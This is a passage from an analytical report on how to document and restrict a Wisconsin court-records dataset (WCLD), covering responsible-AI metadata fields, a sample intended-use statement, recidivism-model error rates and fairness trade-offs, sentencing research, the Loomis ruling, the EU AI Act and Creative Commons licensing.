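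MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) defines 20 such fields, most of them optional in practice because few publishers had to fill them in. In May 2026, the chairs of the NeurIPS datasets track announced that every dataset submission must include a minimum set of eight fields (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, 2026). They said reviewers would flag any submission without the full set and warned that missing answers could be grounds for rejection.

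| Field | What authors had to provide |
|---|---|
| `rai:dataLimitations` | Gaps, quality problems and uses the authors do not recommend |
| `rai:dataBiases` | Known or suspected biases, the groups they affect and the likely effect on models |
| `rai:personalSensitiveInformation` | Personal or sensitive information in the data |
| `rai:dataUseCases` | What the data are meant to measure, evidence that they do so, and the uses for which the authors have and have not established this |
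| `rai:dataSocialImpact` | Possible benefits and harms, including misuse, and any steps to reduce the harms |
| `rai:hasSyntheticData` | Whether the dataset contains synthetic data |
| `prov:wasDerivedFrom` | Links to the source datasets |
| `prov:wasGeneratedBy` | How people or software collected, cleaned and labelled the data |

WCLD came out three years before this rule. Its makers could have filled in several fields from their existing datasheet, but the fourth would have been difficult because they would have had to either show that a new case in Wisconsin's courts reliably measures reoffending or list recidivism prediction as a use for which they had not shown this.

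NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for completing the fields, gives better advice than the field names suggest. It tells authors to name any use that people should strictly avoid, especially where misuse could do real harm, and to list tasks for which they have no evidence of validity, even if these look like natural extensions of the dataset's purpose. For court records released to study risk scores, the obvious extension is using them to produce such scores.

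NeurIPS listed gender, age, geography, socio-economic status, health, and political or religious beliefs, among other things, under the field for sensitive information, but omitted race and criminal history. This is a serious gap, because an author who worked through the list for WCLD could mention only sex, age and neighbourhood income. The MLCommons specification allows authors to add other categories, and anyone who publishes criminal records should do so. NeurIPS could easily add race and criminal history to its list.

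The synthetic-data field also needs more than a yes or no, because the court cases in WCLD are real but GPT-4 wrote the violence labels and the explanations published with them. The safest course would be to answer yes and use the last field to describe GPT-4's part, including the date, the prompt and the lack of any accuracy check.

Standard fields make a statement easier to find but don't make it true or clear. NeurIPS's validator checks that a file is sufficiently complete and in the correct format. Most RAI fields contain free text, so a program can display a ban on sentencing tools but can't readily tell whether a user is building one. Britain's Open Data Institute describes a more ambitious approach in which data portals include standard permission codes that AI agents can check before using a dataset. That check would still depend on an honest and accurate description of the intended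 use.

### A model statement

The statement below is an invented example for a dataset with the same contents as WCLD, whose makers have not adopted it. It is written for gated access. The right-hand column shows where each clause would go in the metadata.

| Clause | Wording | Metadata field |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | We made this file to help people study how Wisconsin courts sentence the people they convict, and where predictions based on court records go wrong. | `rai:dataUseCases` |
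| Permitted users | Researchers, journalists, lawyers and public bodies may apply. You must give your name, describe your project and accept these terms. You do not need a university post. | `license`, `rai:dataSocialImpact` |
| Supported questions | You can compare sentences between judges, counties and years. You can also study who returns to Wisconsin's courts after probation or a short sentence. | `rai:dataUseCases` |
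| Unsupported claims | The file cannot tell you which groups commit more crime or how risky someone is before trial. A new court case is not the same as a new offence. Officials supplied the race labels. The outcome is missing in 12.9% of black defendants' cases and 6.7% of white defendants' cases. | `rai:dataLimitations`, `rai:dataBiases` |
| Sensitive content | Each row gives a real person's conviction, earlier offences, race, sex, age and type of neighbourhood. We did not ask these people for consent. We removed their names, but the court website could help someone identify them. Do not try to identify anyone. | `rai:personalSensitiveInformation` |
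| Ban on use in court | Do not use this file, or a model trained on it, to help decide anyone's bail, sentence, parole or supervision. The outcome depends on whom police arrest and prosecutors charge, so a high score may reflect their decisions as well as the person's behaviour. | `rai:dataLimitations` |
| Ban on other decisions about people | Do not use it to choose employees, tenants or borrowers, or to direct police patrols. People in the file could lose work or housing over records that they cannot correct here. | `rai:dataLimitations` |
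| Models for research | You may train a model to predict new court cases if your aim is to study its errors. Do not publish the trained model or give it to anyone who makes decisions about defendants. | `rai:dataUseCases`, `rai:dataSocialImpact` |
| Reconsidering the ban | We will reconsider the ban on use in court only if independent researchers show that the outcome measures offending equally well for every racial group, and a panel that includes people with convictions agrees. Higher accuracy is not enough. The ban stands until we announce a change on the download page. | `rai:dataReleaseMaintenancePlan` |
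| Contact | Write to the data steward at the address on the download page if you are unsure about a use, want to report misuse or think you are in the file. We reply within 20 working days. | `creator`, `publisher` |

The last two clauses do not fit the NeurIPS minimum set. No field deals specifically with lifting a ban. The nearest match is the wider MLCommons specification's maintenance field, which covers updates, maintainers and the policy for retiring a dataset. The contact details go in the ordinary fields for the dataset's creator and publisher.

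The clause on permitted users is deliberately wider than WCLD's. It would admit the newspaper from the earlier table but not allow the university team's experiment on real defendants. A dataset's makers may have good reasons to admit fewer people, such as being unable to afford to review many applications. They should state their reason, because a journalist who knows that the problem is money can offer to help with it.

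The clause on research models is meant to settle the ambiguity in "train and deploy". Researchers can't study how a recidivism model fails without training one, so a complete ban on training would prevent much of the work WCLD's makers wanted to encourage. But a simple model is easy to reuse. If a researcher publishes the coefficients of a logistic regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of a few facts, a county employee can put them in a spreadsheet and start scoring defendants. Withholding the coefficients makes it harder for other scientists to check the result, because under this statement they would have to apply for the data and train the model again.

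The condition for lifting the ban is also hard to meet, because nobody has a reliable record of who offended. Makers who believe that no evidence could justify the use should write a permanent ban instead of setting a condition that nobody can meet. Some objections to risk scores in sentencing do not depend on data quality, and a maker who holds them has no reason to promise a review.

A shared contact address is safer than an individual's. The WCLD datasheet lists one professor's university email for questions, and that address may stop working if the professor changes jobs.

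### Common failures

The most common failure is a generic caveat such as "The data may contain bias", which applies to almost any dataset and gives users nothing to act on. NeurIPS's editor warns authors against almost exactly this phrase and asks them to describe the actual distribution instead. The next table shows some familiar caveats rewritten with facts about WCLD.

| Generic caveat | Useful replacement |
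|---|---|
| The data may contain bias. | We left the outcome blank after sentences of more than 180 days, which affects black defendants' cases almost twice as often as white defendants'. |
| Some labels may be inaccurate. | GPT-4 sorted about 45,000 charge descriptions into violent and non-violent. Nobody measured how often it was wrong. |
| Results may not generalise. | The file covers convictions in Wisconsin in cases filed from 2000 to 2018. It misses new offences in other states. |
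| Please use the data responsibly. | Do not use the data to help decide anyone's bail, sentence or parole. |

Ash and colleagues do much better than the left-hand column on most points. For instance, they explain that they lacked jail and prison records and that their data probably undercount prior offences in older cases. They are vaguer about how researchers should use the data. They expect researchers to "follow practices for responsible use of criminal justice data" but refer them to another paper for the details, which a researcher with a deadline may never read.

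Another failure is to put the limits where few people will look. WCLD's abstract describes the dataset's size, contents and possible research uses, but gives no limits on its use. The main text discusses intended uses only after the prediction results, and the explicit ban on other purposes is in an appendix. The acknowledgement that users must make before downloading partly compensates for this. The warning about the COMPAS data is even harder to find, because it is in the third appendix of a survey whose first appendix alone describes 226 datasets.

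The *Cambridge Law Corpus*, a collection of over 250,000 British court cases, puts its restriction in a better place. The description on its university repository page states that access to the full dataset is for research only, "due to ethical considerations". That reason is too vague, but visitors at least learn of the restriction before deciding whether to use the data.

A dataset's makers can briefly state the main ban in the abstract and at the top of the download page. They can also choose column names that describe what the data record. WCLD calls its outcome "recid", which a hurried user will take to mean that the person committed another crime. A name such as "new_wi_case_2yr" would be clearer, and it would stay with the file when somebody copied it without the documentation.

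Example code or results released with a dataset can also undermine the statement. Ash and colleagues call recidivism the "prediction variable", supply two ready-made splits of the data into training and test sets, and report how well two standard models predict it. They stress that the results are "for reference only" and that the data can be used in other ways. But machine-learning researchers routinely treat the first published accuracy figure for a dataset as a score to beat. A student can start trying to improve on it within minutes, but would have to design a study from scratch to compare judges.

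The better of the two models used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. It used the defendant's sex, type of offence, criminal history, age at judgment and age at first offence to predict whether they would return to court, and was right in 65.9% of test cases. Of the cases with a known outcome, 57.8% show no new offence, so a rule predicting that nobody will return would be right about that often without any data on the defendant. The model improves on this rule by about eight percentage points. It misses half of the people who do return, and its published error rates imply that about 38% of those it predicts will return have no recorded new offence.

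Ash and colleagues left the simple rule out of their table. Putting it in the first row would have shown readers how little the model adds. The false positive rates by group would also have been a more useful result to lead with. XGBoost's rate was 32.7% for Native American defendants and 20.2% for Hispanic defendants, and the gaps between groups were wider than for the less accurate model. A contest to raise accuracy on WCLD could therefore make the errors more unequal.

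The makers of a similar dataset could present such a table as a study of errors, with the group differences first and overall accuracy last. They could also publish a second worked example on a question the data are better suited to, such as how much judges differ in their sentences for the same class of offence. Students who copied the code from that example would start with one of the statement's recommended uses.

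## Why guidance opposes recidivism predictors in sentencing

Researchers who forbid courts to use their dataset in sentencing can cite official advice, though most of it does not recommend a complete ban. The National Center for State Courts, which advises American state courts, says judges may use risk scores to plan an offender's supervision but not to justify a heavier or lighter punishment. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections gives judges a similar instruction. Eric Holder, then US attorney general, endorsed the scores for planning prisoners' return to society but warned against using them in sentencing. The American Bar Association, however, has urged states to adopt risk assessment. All these positions appear in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling published by FindLaw.

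Many courts use the scores despite this guidance. In the *Online Appendix* to a study of Virginia's courts, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) list 27 states with some form of risk assessment at sentencing and six more where at least one county uses or permits it. The case for a ban therefore needs to persuade officials whose counties already have a tool.

### How often the WCLD model is wrong

XGBoost, the better of the two models that Ash and colleagues trained on WCLD, has an AUC of 0.70. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1. The WCLD figure is typical of tools already in use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite reviews that found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments,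 and 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger studies of sentencing instruments.

To see how many people such a model gets wrong, take 1,000 WCLD cases with a known outcome. At the recorded rate of 42.21%, 422 defendants have a new offence and 578 do not. The model misses 50.08% of the first group and wrongly flags 22.44% of the second:

- 422 × 0.4992 = 211 flagged, with a recorded new offence
- 422 × 0.5008 = 211 missed
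- 578 × 0.2244 = 130 flagged, with no recorded new offence
- 578 × 0.7756 = 448 correctly left unflagged

The model flags about 340 people, which matches the published rate of 34.05%. If a judge added a year in custody for each of them, people with no recorded new offence would serve about 130 of those years.

The next table repeats the calculation for each racial group. Rounding accounts for small differences in the totals.

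| Racial group in the official record | Recorded new offence, per 1,000 | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Missed | False positive rate | Share of flags that prove right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 403 | 197 | 129 | 206 | 0.22 | 60% |
| Black | 464 | 242 | 131 | 222 | 0.25 | 65% |
| Hispanic | 388 | 168 | 123 | 220 | 0.20 | 58% |
| Native American | 565 | 337 | 142 | 227 | 0.33 | 70% |
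| Asian | 378 | 191 | 137 | 187 | 0.22 | 58% |

The team's other model, a more cautious logistic regression, wrongly flags 89 people per 1,000 instead of 130 but misses 265 instead of 211. Statistics can't settle which model is better, because that depends on how many unnecessary prison terms a court would accept to prevent one offence.

More columns might not help much either. Stevenson and Doleac tested this on Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders, a points checklist with an AUC of 0.579. They built an alternative using a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, and gave it exact ages, fuller criminal histories and race. Its AUC was 0.591. Virginia's defendants resemble one another more than WCLD's do, which makes them harder to rank, but the result suggests that court records contain limited information about who will reoffend.

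These error rates justify caution but only weakly support a ban, since judges without a score also make mistakes. The WCLD figures also leave out defendants with sentences over 180 days, so nobody has tested the model on the people for whom a judge is choosing between long terms.

### Why the errors cannot be equal for every group

Among defendants with no later offence on record, the WCLD model is about 1.6 times as likely to give a false warning of reoffending for Native Americans as for Hispanics. But its warnings are right more often for Native American defendants (70%) than for Hispanic defendants (58%). A critic could cite the first comparison as evidence of bias against Native American defendants, and a company selling the model could cite the second to deny it.

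ProPublica and Northpointe had much the same argument about COMPAS. ProPublica pointed out that the false positive rate was almost twice as high for black defendants as for white ones. Northpointe replied that, among people with higher scores, a fairly similar share of each group did not reoffend.

A small example shows why they could both be right. Suppose a score has two levels, high and low. In both group A and group B, 60% of people with a high score reoffend, as do 20% of people with a low score. The score is then calibrated, meaning that a given score carries the same risk in either group. Group A has more people with high scores.

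| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| High score | 50 | 25 |
| Low score | 50 | 75 |
| Reoffend | 40 | 30 |
| Do not reoffend | 60 | 70 |
| High score but no reoffence | 20 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 14% |
| Low score but reoffend | 10 | 15 |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 25% | 50% |

A court could raise group B's false positive rate to 33% by also flagging about 17 of its low-scoring members. But then only 44% of the flagged people in group B would reoffend, compared with 60% in group A, so a flag would indicate a different risk of reoffending in each group. The share of reoffenders who are not flagged would also still differ between the groups.

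The general rule follows from counting. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *m* the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and *v* the share of its flags that prove right. Correct flags make up *p*(1 − *m*) of the group, so wrong flags make up *p*(1 − *m*)(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing by the share who do not reoffend gives

false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − *m*).

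If a predictor has the same positive predictive value (*v*) and false negative rate (*m*) for two groups, but the groups reoffend at different rates (*p*), its false positive rates must differ. In 2017 Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, published proofs of this conflict between fairness measures, which Ash and colleagues cite among the limits of algorithms. A calibrated score can have equal error rates only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly.

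The racial gap in COMPAS's error rates doesn't depend on anything specific to Northpointe's questionnaire. Ash and colleagues quote results from a logistic regression that another team trained on the COMPAS data. Its false positive rate was 35% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants, and it missed 31% of the black defendants who reoffended and 61% of the white defendants who did.

Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, argues that treating everyone by the same rule cannot produce equal results when people start from unequal positions, so the court has to decide which kind of equality it wants. The same arithmetic applies to a judge who sorts defendants by intuition, so it doesn't show that a score is worse than a judge. But it does mean that nobody can promise to lift a ban once a "fair" model exists without first saying which measure of fairness they mean. For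 recorded arrests or convictions, *p* itself also partly reflects policing.

### A forecast does not show what a sentence would change

Suppose one defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending whether he goes to jail or gets probation. Another has a 40% chance after jail but 20% if she gets drug treatment. A risk score ranks the man higher, though the judge's choice changes the chance of reoffending only for the woman.

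*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) sorts defendants into four groups by how cash bail would affect them: those who would stay out of trouble with or without it, those who would reoffend either way, those it would keep from offending, and those it would cause to offend. An ordinary risk score estimates only what happens without the intervention, so it can't separate the people bail would help from those it would harm.

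Comparing past outcomes doesn't solve the problem. In the Utah data that Imai and colleagues analysed, a standard pretrial tool recommended release without cash bail for many defendants. Among those whose judge had not seen the recommendation, 9.8% of the people released without cash bail had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. Bail may have raised the rate, or the judge may have spotted the riskier defendants.

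WCLD has the same weakness. Each outcome follows the sentence a judge chose, so a model trained on the dataset estimates who returns to court under existing practice. A judge can't use it to determine whether six months in jail would work better than probation for a particular defendant. This objection would remain even if the model were far more accurate, which makes it one of the best reasons for a ban.

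Green adds that a forecast of crime makes release look worse than it is. People in custody have little chance to offend outside, but the score omits illness, lost work, damage to families and any later crime that imprisonment causes. The evidence on later crime is mixed. Green cites research finding that pretrial detention did not reduce future offending, because it made people more likely to offend later. But in a 2019 working paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac compared similar defendants on either side of a Virginia score cut-off and found that incarceration reduced recidivism for up to seven years after sentencing, including the time in custody. A dataset's documentation should say that the score omits these effects, without claiming that prison always increases crime.

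### Other places and later years

A model can also become less reliable when a court uses it somewhere new. Suppose the WCLD model kept the same error rates in a place where only 30% of defendants returned to court. Per 1,000 cases, it would flag 150 people correctly and 157 wrongly. The share of flags that were correct would fall from 62% to 49%, and nothing on the judge's screen would show the drop.

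Tests of COMPAS in California have also produced conflicting results. According to the Loomis ruling, a 2007 study for the state's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's inmates. A second study in 2010 found it reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies check calibration, the property most likely to worsen when the rate of reoffending changes.

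The meaning of score labels varies even more. Bao and colleagues cite research in which the predicted chance of rearrest for a "high-risk" person ranged from 10% to 42%, depending on the instrument. Green reports that in some tools the highest category has a rearrest rate as low as 3.8%. A judge who moves to another county may reasonably assume that "high" means the same level of risk there, when it may not.

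A state could deal with much of this by regularly testing its tool on recent cases and adjusting the scores, as the Loomis court expected. But a published dataset stays the same unless someone updates it. WCLD's cases end in 2018, so a model trained on it today would learn from old information about how people offend and how police respond. WCLD's documentation should include a warning to courts that the data are out of date, though a newer release would remove this objection.

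### Punishment for expected conduct

Most people think a sentence should at least partly reflect what the offender did. A recidivism score predicts what someone with similar characteristics might do next, and some of those characteristics are not blameworthy.

Virginia's checklist for nonviolent offenders gave 13 points for being under 30 and only nine for five or more earlier terms in jail or prison. It also used gender, employment and marital status. The checklist counted youth against defendants, although courts have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency because young people are more impulsive and so less to blame. Similarly, Wisconsin's corrections department told its staff that COMPAS would give a medium or high violence score to a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision, even if that person had never committed a violent offence.

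The Loomis court listed deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation as the main purposes of sentencing, and called a risk tool "a poor fit" for setting the length and severity of a sentence.

A common reply is the legal scholar Norval Morris's theory of limiting retributivism, which allows a judge to consider risk when choosing within a range of punishments that are not undeserved. *Assessing Risk*, in the Duke law journal *Judicature*, says that the use of risk assessment in sentencing has generally followed this approach. Nobody gets more punishment than they deserve, and people with low scores may get less. But if two people commit the same theft and only the older one goes home because of his age, the younger one may still feel that he is serving time for being 20. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to support a permanent ban, because better data would not change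 it. Someone who accepts Morris's theory has reason to allow the scores only for leniency.

### The case for using the scores

People who favour risk scores usually compare them with judges' unaided decisions. The Loomis court complained that decisions about treatment and supervision had often rested on a judge's intuition or an officer's standard practice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that fatigue or a defendant's demeanour can sway a judge. A checklist gives the same facts the same weight every time. It may also be simple enough for a defence lawyer to check the arithmetic. Simple checklists have often predicted about as well as complex models.

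The possible gains from predicting risk are large. Stevenson and Doleac's working paper cites a simulation of bail decisions in which an algorithm cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. The same research suggested that an algorithm could also reduce racial disparities. The American Bar Association worried that putting low-risk offenders among higher-risk ones could make the low-risk offenders more likely to reoffend, which would give a court a reason to identify them and keep them out of prison.

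A low score might also give a judge the confidence to be lenient. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that the public blames them more for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. A judge could point to the low score to defend a lenient sentence.

If the scores did reduce both imprisonment and crime, banning a dataset would harm people, including defendants. Field studies are needed to find out whether they do.

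### What happened in Virginia

Virginia abolished parole in the 1990s and wanted to free prison beds for violent offenders, so its legislature set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. In July 2002 the state introduced the nonviolent checklist across its courts. The sentencing commission had developed it from 1,500 past cases to predict a new felony conviction within three years. It applied to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended custody. If someone scored below a cut-off, a box on the first page of the guidelines carried a recommendation that the judge consider an alternative punishment. Judges could ignore this recommendation.

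Stevenson and Doleac first compared otherwise similar people just below and just above the cut-off. They then measured the overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible cases before and after the tool was introduced. The table combines results from the working paper and the appendix. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off, compared with just above | 6 points less likely to go to jail or prison; sentences about 23% shorter |
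| Overall change in the incarceration rate | +1.0 point (−0.7 to +2.7) |
| Overall change in new felony convictions within three years | +0.8 points (−0.2 to +1.8) |
| Defendants under 23, compared with older ones | 4 points more likely to go to jail or prison; sentences about 12% longer |

The scores influenced judges, who followed 44% of the recommendations for diversion, but incarceration did not fall. People with low scores got shorter sentences and people with high scores got longer ones, even though Virginia had designed the tool only to make sentences lighter. Judges apparently counted the lack of a diversion recommendation against a defendant. This makes it hard to permit the scores for leniency alone, because a judge who sees some defendants marked as low risk will draw conclusions about the rest.

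The working paper reported a small, statistically significant rise in recidivism, but the estimate in the later appendix was not statistically significant. In the published article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the tool brought no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

Judges ignored more than half of the diversion advice, so supporters can reply that the judges were at fault. Stevenson and Doleac simulated full compliance, and the result depended on how they defined it. If every low-risk defendant had avoided custody, the incarceration rate would have fallen by 19 percentage points. If some low-risk defendants had instead received a year in jail, and high-risk defendants the average sentence for their score, it would have risen by five. In the working paper's simulation, full compliance raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage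 points relative to older defendants, and their relative sentence length by 53%. In practice, judges softened that effect by continuing to treat youth as a reason for leniency. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* cites this as evidence that a proxy for reoffending can't serve all the aims of a sentence at once.

The working paper found no statewide change in racial disparities, though it couldn't rule out a moderate increase in black defendants' sentences. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the tool. After the tool arrived, black defendants also got sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same judge, risk score and recommended sentence.

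Virginia designed its separate tool for sex offenders to permit longer sentences for people with high scores, but among people convicted of rape, it lowered the incarceration rate by five percentage points and shortened sentences by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that low scores gave judges political cover for leniency. Supporters can fairly cite the reduction in imprisonment, though the legislature wanted an increase.

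Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a more favourable study of over 50,000 Virginia convictions. A recommendation for an alternative punishment raised the chance of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. This is compatible with the results of Stevenson and Doleac, who also found more leniency for people who got the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac's overall figure also includes people who did not get it and fared worse.

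Yi-Jen Ho, who led the Tulane study, also found that about 14% of people reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation for an alternative, compared with 25.71% when the judge chose incarceration. He concludes that following the advice reduces recidivism. But judges may have jailed people who worried them for reasons missing from the score, and those people might have reoffended more anyway. Among similar offenders with a recommendation, Ho found that black defendants were 6% less likely to get an alternative and served about a month longer on average.

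### Randomised trials in bail hearings

Trials that randomise whether judges see the scores give a cleaner test, but the main ones are about bail. Judges have fewer aims when setting bail than when sentencing, so the scores should, if anything, look more useful in these trials than they would in sentencing.

One trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, whose court records are also in WCLD. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which rates people awaiting trial from their age and criminal history. A judge saw the score in a randomly chosen half of the cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the interim data. The judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and 75% after seeing it, but decisions became no more accurate. If the court had always followed the PSA,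 it would have made more mistakes about who would miss a hearing or commit a violent offence, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have done neither.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from a PSA trial, also found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The score seemed to make decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky, while the racial gap hardly changed.

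In Utah the PSA was more lenient than the judges. Imai and colleagues' figures imply that when the PSA recommended waiving cash bail, judges did so in about 20% of cases if they had not seen its advice and about 28% if they had. The score seems to have reduced the use of cash bail somewhat, although judges still rejected most of its recommendations for release.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their wider review that such tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. The evidence shows that an accurate forecast is not enough to produce the promised benefits, and a dataset's makers can say so without claiming that harm is certain. It does not show that every score makes courts harsher or less accurate.

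### The warnings required in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a secret formula, and that it scored him as a member of a group and took his gender into account.

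The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Eric Loomis in July 2016. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when diverting low-risk people from prison, deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision, and setting the terms of that supervision. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to incarcerate someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision is safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

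These rules are hard to separate in practice, because a judge who diverts someone from prison because of a low score is using the score to decide whether to incarcerate. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge later said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. One justice wrote separately to stress that judges may consider the score but not rely on it. Another noted that lawyers on both sides could not answer many of the court's questions about how COMPAS worked, and criticised her colleagues for refusing a brief from Northpointe.

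The court also required five warnings in any presentence report that contains a COMPAS score. The table shows how each would apply if a county replaced COMPAS with a public model trained on WCLD.

| Warning about COMPAS | A public model trained on WCLD |
|---|---|
| The company keeps the weights and calculation secret. | Anyone could inspect them. |
| The scores identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk person. | The warning still applies. |
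| Some studies suggest that the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. | The warning still applies, and the published error rates support it. |
| The tool uses a national sample and has no validation for Wisconsin. It needs regular checks as populations change. | The data come from Wisconsin, but the cases end in 2018. |
| The developer did not design the tool for sentencing. | A county could design one for sentencing, although WCLD's makers collected the data for research. |

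A WCLD model would thus avoid two of the simplest complaints about COMPAS, its secrecy and its lack of Wisconsin data. The other objections would still apply, but a county official could sincerely believe that these two changes made the model suitable for sentencing.

### The EU AI Act

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or from an assessment of their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

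A tool that scored people only on age, employment and neighbourhood would probably be illegal. One that also used the facts of a proven offence might not be banned, but it could still count as high-risk. That category includes systems used by or for law-enforcement authorities to assess the risk of reoffending, if they do not rely solely on profiling, and systems that help judges apply the law to the facts of a case. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, document the system and allow for human oversight. A points checklist that an officer adds up by hand may not count as AI, in which case the Act would not cover it.

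The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending regulation appeared on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and was in force by 29 July (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A Council statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include most sentencing software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. Orrick adds that the amendments widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which could help developers test a tool's errors by race.

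European law therefore doesn't support the claim that every recidivism predictor is illegal. By contrast, several American states require officials to give judges risk assessments at sentencing. Dataset makers who don't want their data used in court have to prohibit that use themselves.

### Language models in sentencing

Most risk tools in use are still simple statistical checklists. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real-world tool built with advanced machine learning, a random forest used by Pennsylvania's parole board.

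Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model on the Dane County bail cases and found that replacing the judge with the model made decisions less accurate. The test was done in 2024 and current models are far more capable, so the result is weak evidence of how well a new one would predict.

Other objections would remain even if the predictions improved. A checklist gives the same score to the same facts, whereas GPT-4 was inconsistent when it labelled WCLD's charges. A defendant can dispute the 13 points for his age, but a language model gives him no comparable item to dispute, and the explanation it writes may not reflect how it reached its answer. A judge in the EU who used a language model to help apply the law to a defendant's case would probably be using what EU law classes as a high-risk system, though the main rules for such systems will not apply until December 2027.

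## Whether licences and warnings restrain users

WCLD's makers intended it only for academic research, but a county court could probably train a sentencing tool on it without breaking the licence. The licence forbids commercial use, and a court that builds a tool for its own judges isn't selling anything. The datasheet does exclude the court, but it has less legal force than the licence.

An intended-use statement is a request that creates no legal duty by itself, though someone who ignores it may annoy colleagues or have a paper rejected. A licence lets people do things that the law reserves for a work's owner, such as copying it, on certain conditions. Those conditions matter only to people who need the permission. A contract can cover material that nobody owns, because it rests on the user's promise, but it binds only those who agreed to it.

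WCLD has a statement in its datasheet and a Creative Commons BY-NC-SA 4.0 licence. Users must also acknowledge that the data are for research only before downloading them. That acknowledgement might count as a contract, depending on its wording. A user who ticks "I agree to use the data only for academic research" has made a promise, but ticking "I understand that these data are for research" arguably only confirms that the user has read a notice.

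### The licence and the acknowledgement

The letters BY-NC-SA stand for attribution, non-commercial and share-alike. Anyone who shares WCLD must credit its makers and link to the licence, and must release any adapted version under the same licence or an equivalent one. The use must also be non-commercial, which Creative Commons, the non-profit that publishes the licence, defines as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation".

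According to Creative Commons' *NonCommercial interpretation*, whether a use is non-commercial depends on its purpose and not on the user. A company may use data licensed for non-commercial use if its use meets the definition, and a charity can break the licence. The definition includes the word "primarily" because no activity is completely separate from commerce.

"Non-commercial" is therefore much wider than "academic research only". Suppose a civil-rights group uses WCLD to compare judges' sentences and publishes a free report. The licence allows this, but the datasheet doesn't. Creative Commons warns that a licensor's own explanation of "non-commercial" never becomes part of the licence, even if it appears in terms of service meant to bind users. It also strongly discourages explanations that narrow what the licence allows. The group could argue that it already had permission under the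 licence. WCLD's makers could reply that the acknowledgement is a separate agreement, which the licence leaves room for.

The acknowledgement also doesn't carry over to copies of the file. The licence allows a researcher to post WCLD on another website for non-commercial purposes. Anyone who downloads that copy automatically receives the licence from WCLD's makers but never sees the acknowledgement. The researcher can't add it, because the licence forbids anyone sharing the data from imposing extra terms that restrict its use. The researcher must keep a link to the original where practicable but doesn't have to include the datasheet.

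WCLD's makers can't easily correct this now because the licence is irrevocable. Even if they stopped distributing the data, people with copies could keep using them under the same terms. Anyone who breaks the terms automatically loses permission to use the data, but regains it by fixing the violation within 30 days of discovering it.

### Four users who want a recidivism model

A university lab that trains a model to study its errors complies with both the licence and the acknowledgement. If the lab later gives the model to a county free of charge, the licence probably allows it, but the acknowledgement might not, depending on whether testing the model on real defendants counts as academic research.

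A vendor that sells risk scores has a commercial purpose, so it breaks the licence if it needs permission to use the data. It is doubtful that it needs permission in the United States. The vendor could also avoid downloading WCLD by using a model that a lab has trained on it and published.

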